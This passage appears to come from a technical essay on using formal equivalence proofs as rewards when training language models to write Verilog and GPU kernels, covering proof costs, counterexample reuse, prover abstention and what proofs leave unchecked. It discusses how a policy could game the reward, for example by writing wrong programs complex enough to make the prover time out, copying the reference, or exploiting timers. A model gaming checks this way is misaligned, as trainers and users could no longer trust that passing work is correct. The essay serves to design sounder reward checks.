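Proofs written by language models cost far more. LARK with GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per proved single-operation kernel, including failed attempts. Attempting all 614,000 rollouts would cost tens of millions of dollars. Proving one rollout for each of the 3,100 tasks in Zhu and colleagues' final training set would cost about $226,000 at that rate.

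Better models need less work for each proof. On the five harder kernels, Claude Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens and proved them all, while GLM 5.3 read 374 million and proved one. The difference in tokens doesn't translate directly into a difference in cost, because the price per token also varies. The more important improvement here is that the stronger model proved kernels the weaker one couldn't.

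### Sampling first, then proving

A trainer can avoid most of this computation by testing every rollout on sampled inputs and trying proofs only for those that pass. LARK already runs a short numerical test before starting a proof. If the solver finds a counterexample, the trainer can add it to the stored test inputs for that task.

In the multiplexer example, the checker would add *s* = 1, *a* = 0, *b* = 1 to its simulation inputs. Every later rollout with the same bug would then fail in simulation, without another proof. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, at most three counterexamples would stop the checker from accepting the three wrong programs. The number of proofs would then depend more on how many different bugs the policy writes than on how many rollouts it produces.

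*FormalRTL* (2026) similarly uses counterexamples to help language models debug their Verilog. It also reports a shortage of well-maintained open-source tools for comparing Verilog with C references, which could be an obstacle for trainers.

The trainer should replay each counterexample before storing it, because one from an induction step may start in a state that the circuit can't reach, and others may break the rules of the task. For a data race, the counterexample is a pair of conflicting threads, and running the same input again may not reproduce the error, so the trainer would have to reject the kernel directly.

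### Rewarding an abstention

The prover will sometimes fail to prove or disprove that a program is correct. If the reward is then 0, the policy learns to avoid correct code that the prover can't handle. One of the ReLU kernels in Browne and colleagues' experiment matched the reference on every input, but the prover couldn't connect its form to the specification. LARK rejects some of the newest GPU instructions. Nvidia's library uses those instructions for batched matrix multiplication and was 1.3 to 2.3 times as fast as the researchers' kernels, so a reward of 0 could train a policy to write slower code.

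Giving a full reward when the prover runs out of time would be worse, because the policy could learn to write wrong programs complicated enough to cause a timeout.

In their GRPO experiments, Zou and colleagues gave a reward of 0.15 to valid assertions that the checker couldn't decide. Even this small reward has the same problem as the staged rewards. If every other rollout in the group gets 0, GRPO gives the undecided one the same advantage as a single correct rollout would get. In their imitation method, they dropped the undecided assertions instead. This avoids rewarding them, but correct code still gets credit only when the checker can prove it.

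A better default when the prover abstains is to fall back on the sampled tests, perhaps with more inputs than usual. Correct code would then keep its reward, and the policy could earn no more by making the prover abstain than it could from sampling alone. Wrong programs that pass the tests and make the prover abstain could still become more common, so the trainer should track how often the prover abstains on each task and examine the rollouts if the rate rises.

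It also helps to find out beforehand which tasks the prover can handle. Zou and colleagues compared each reference with itself, and the checker abstained on 12 of the 79 human-written tasks. Eleven of these required something to happen eventually, with no deadline, which their bounded checker doesn't support. Proof should play no part in the reward for such tasks. Comparing the reference with a second correct solution is a better test, because a design can be easy to compare with itself but hard to compare with a different one.

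### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a program is equivalent to a wrong reference only guarantees that the program is wrong in the same way. For the three KernelBench tasks whose answer is always zero, a prover could correctly certify a kernel that returns zeros without computing anything.

The reference can also differ from the request. In one of Zou and colleagues' experiments, the prompt's example included a clause that disabled the assertion during reset, and the policy copied it. The references had no such clause, so the reward was 0 for the first ten training steps. Rewriting the references fixed the reward, which a more powerful prover could not have done.

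A formal rule used instead of a reference can still accept a faulty design. Yang and colleagues describe a multiplier that should raise a "valid" signal when its result is ready. A natural rule requires the signal and the correct result to appear together within eight ticks. A faulty circuit can raise the signal one tick early, with a wrong result, and still satisfy the rule if the signal is still on when the correct result arrives.

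Every proof also depends on a model of the hardware. *RTLREX* considers only inputs of 0 and 1, which leaves out Verilog's unknown values. LARK's model has unlimited memory, so its proofs don't rule out writes outside the kernel's allocated memory. Browne and colleagues prove equivalence for a sequential version of each kernel and have to trust the program that does the translation. They also assume that PyTorch and the kernel compute exponentials identically, which may not be true if the two run on different devices.

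Finally, a program that copies the reference would pass a proof of equivalence. A proof can expose the kernel that skipped ReLU because the test values were never negative, but it can't show that a program did its own work or that the timer measured all of that work, so the trainer still needs separate checks for both.
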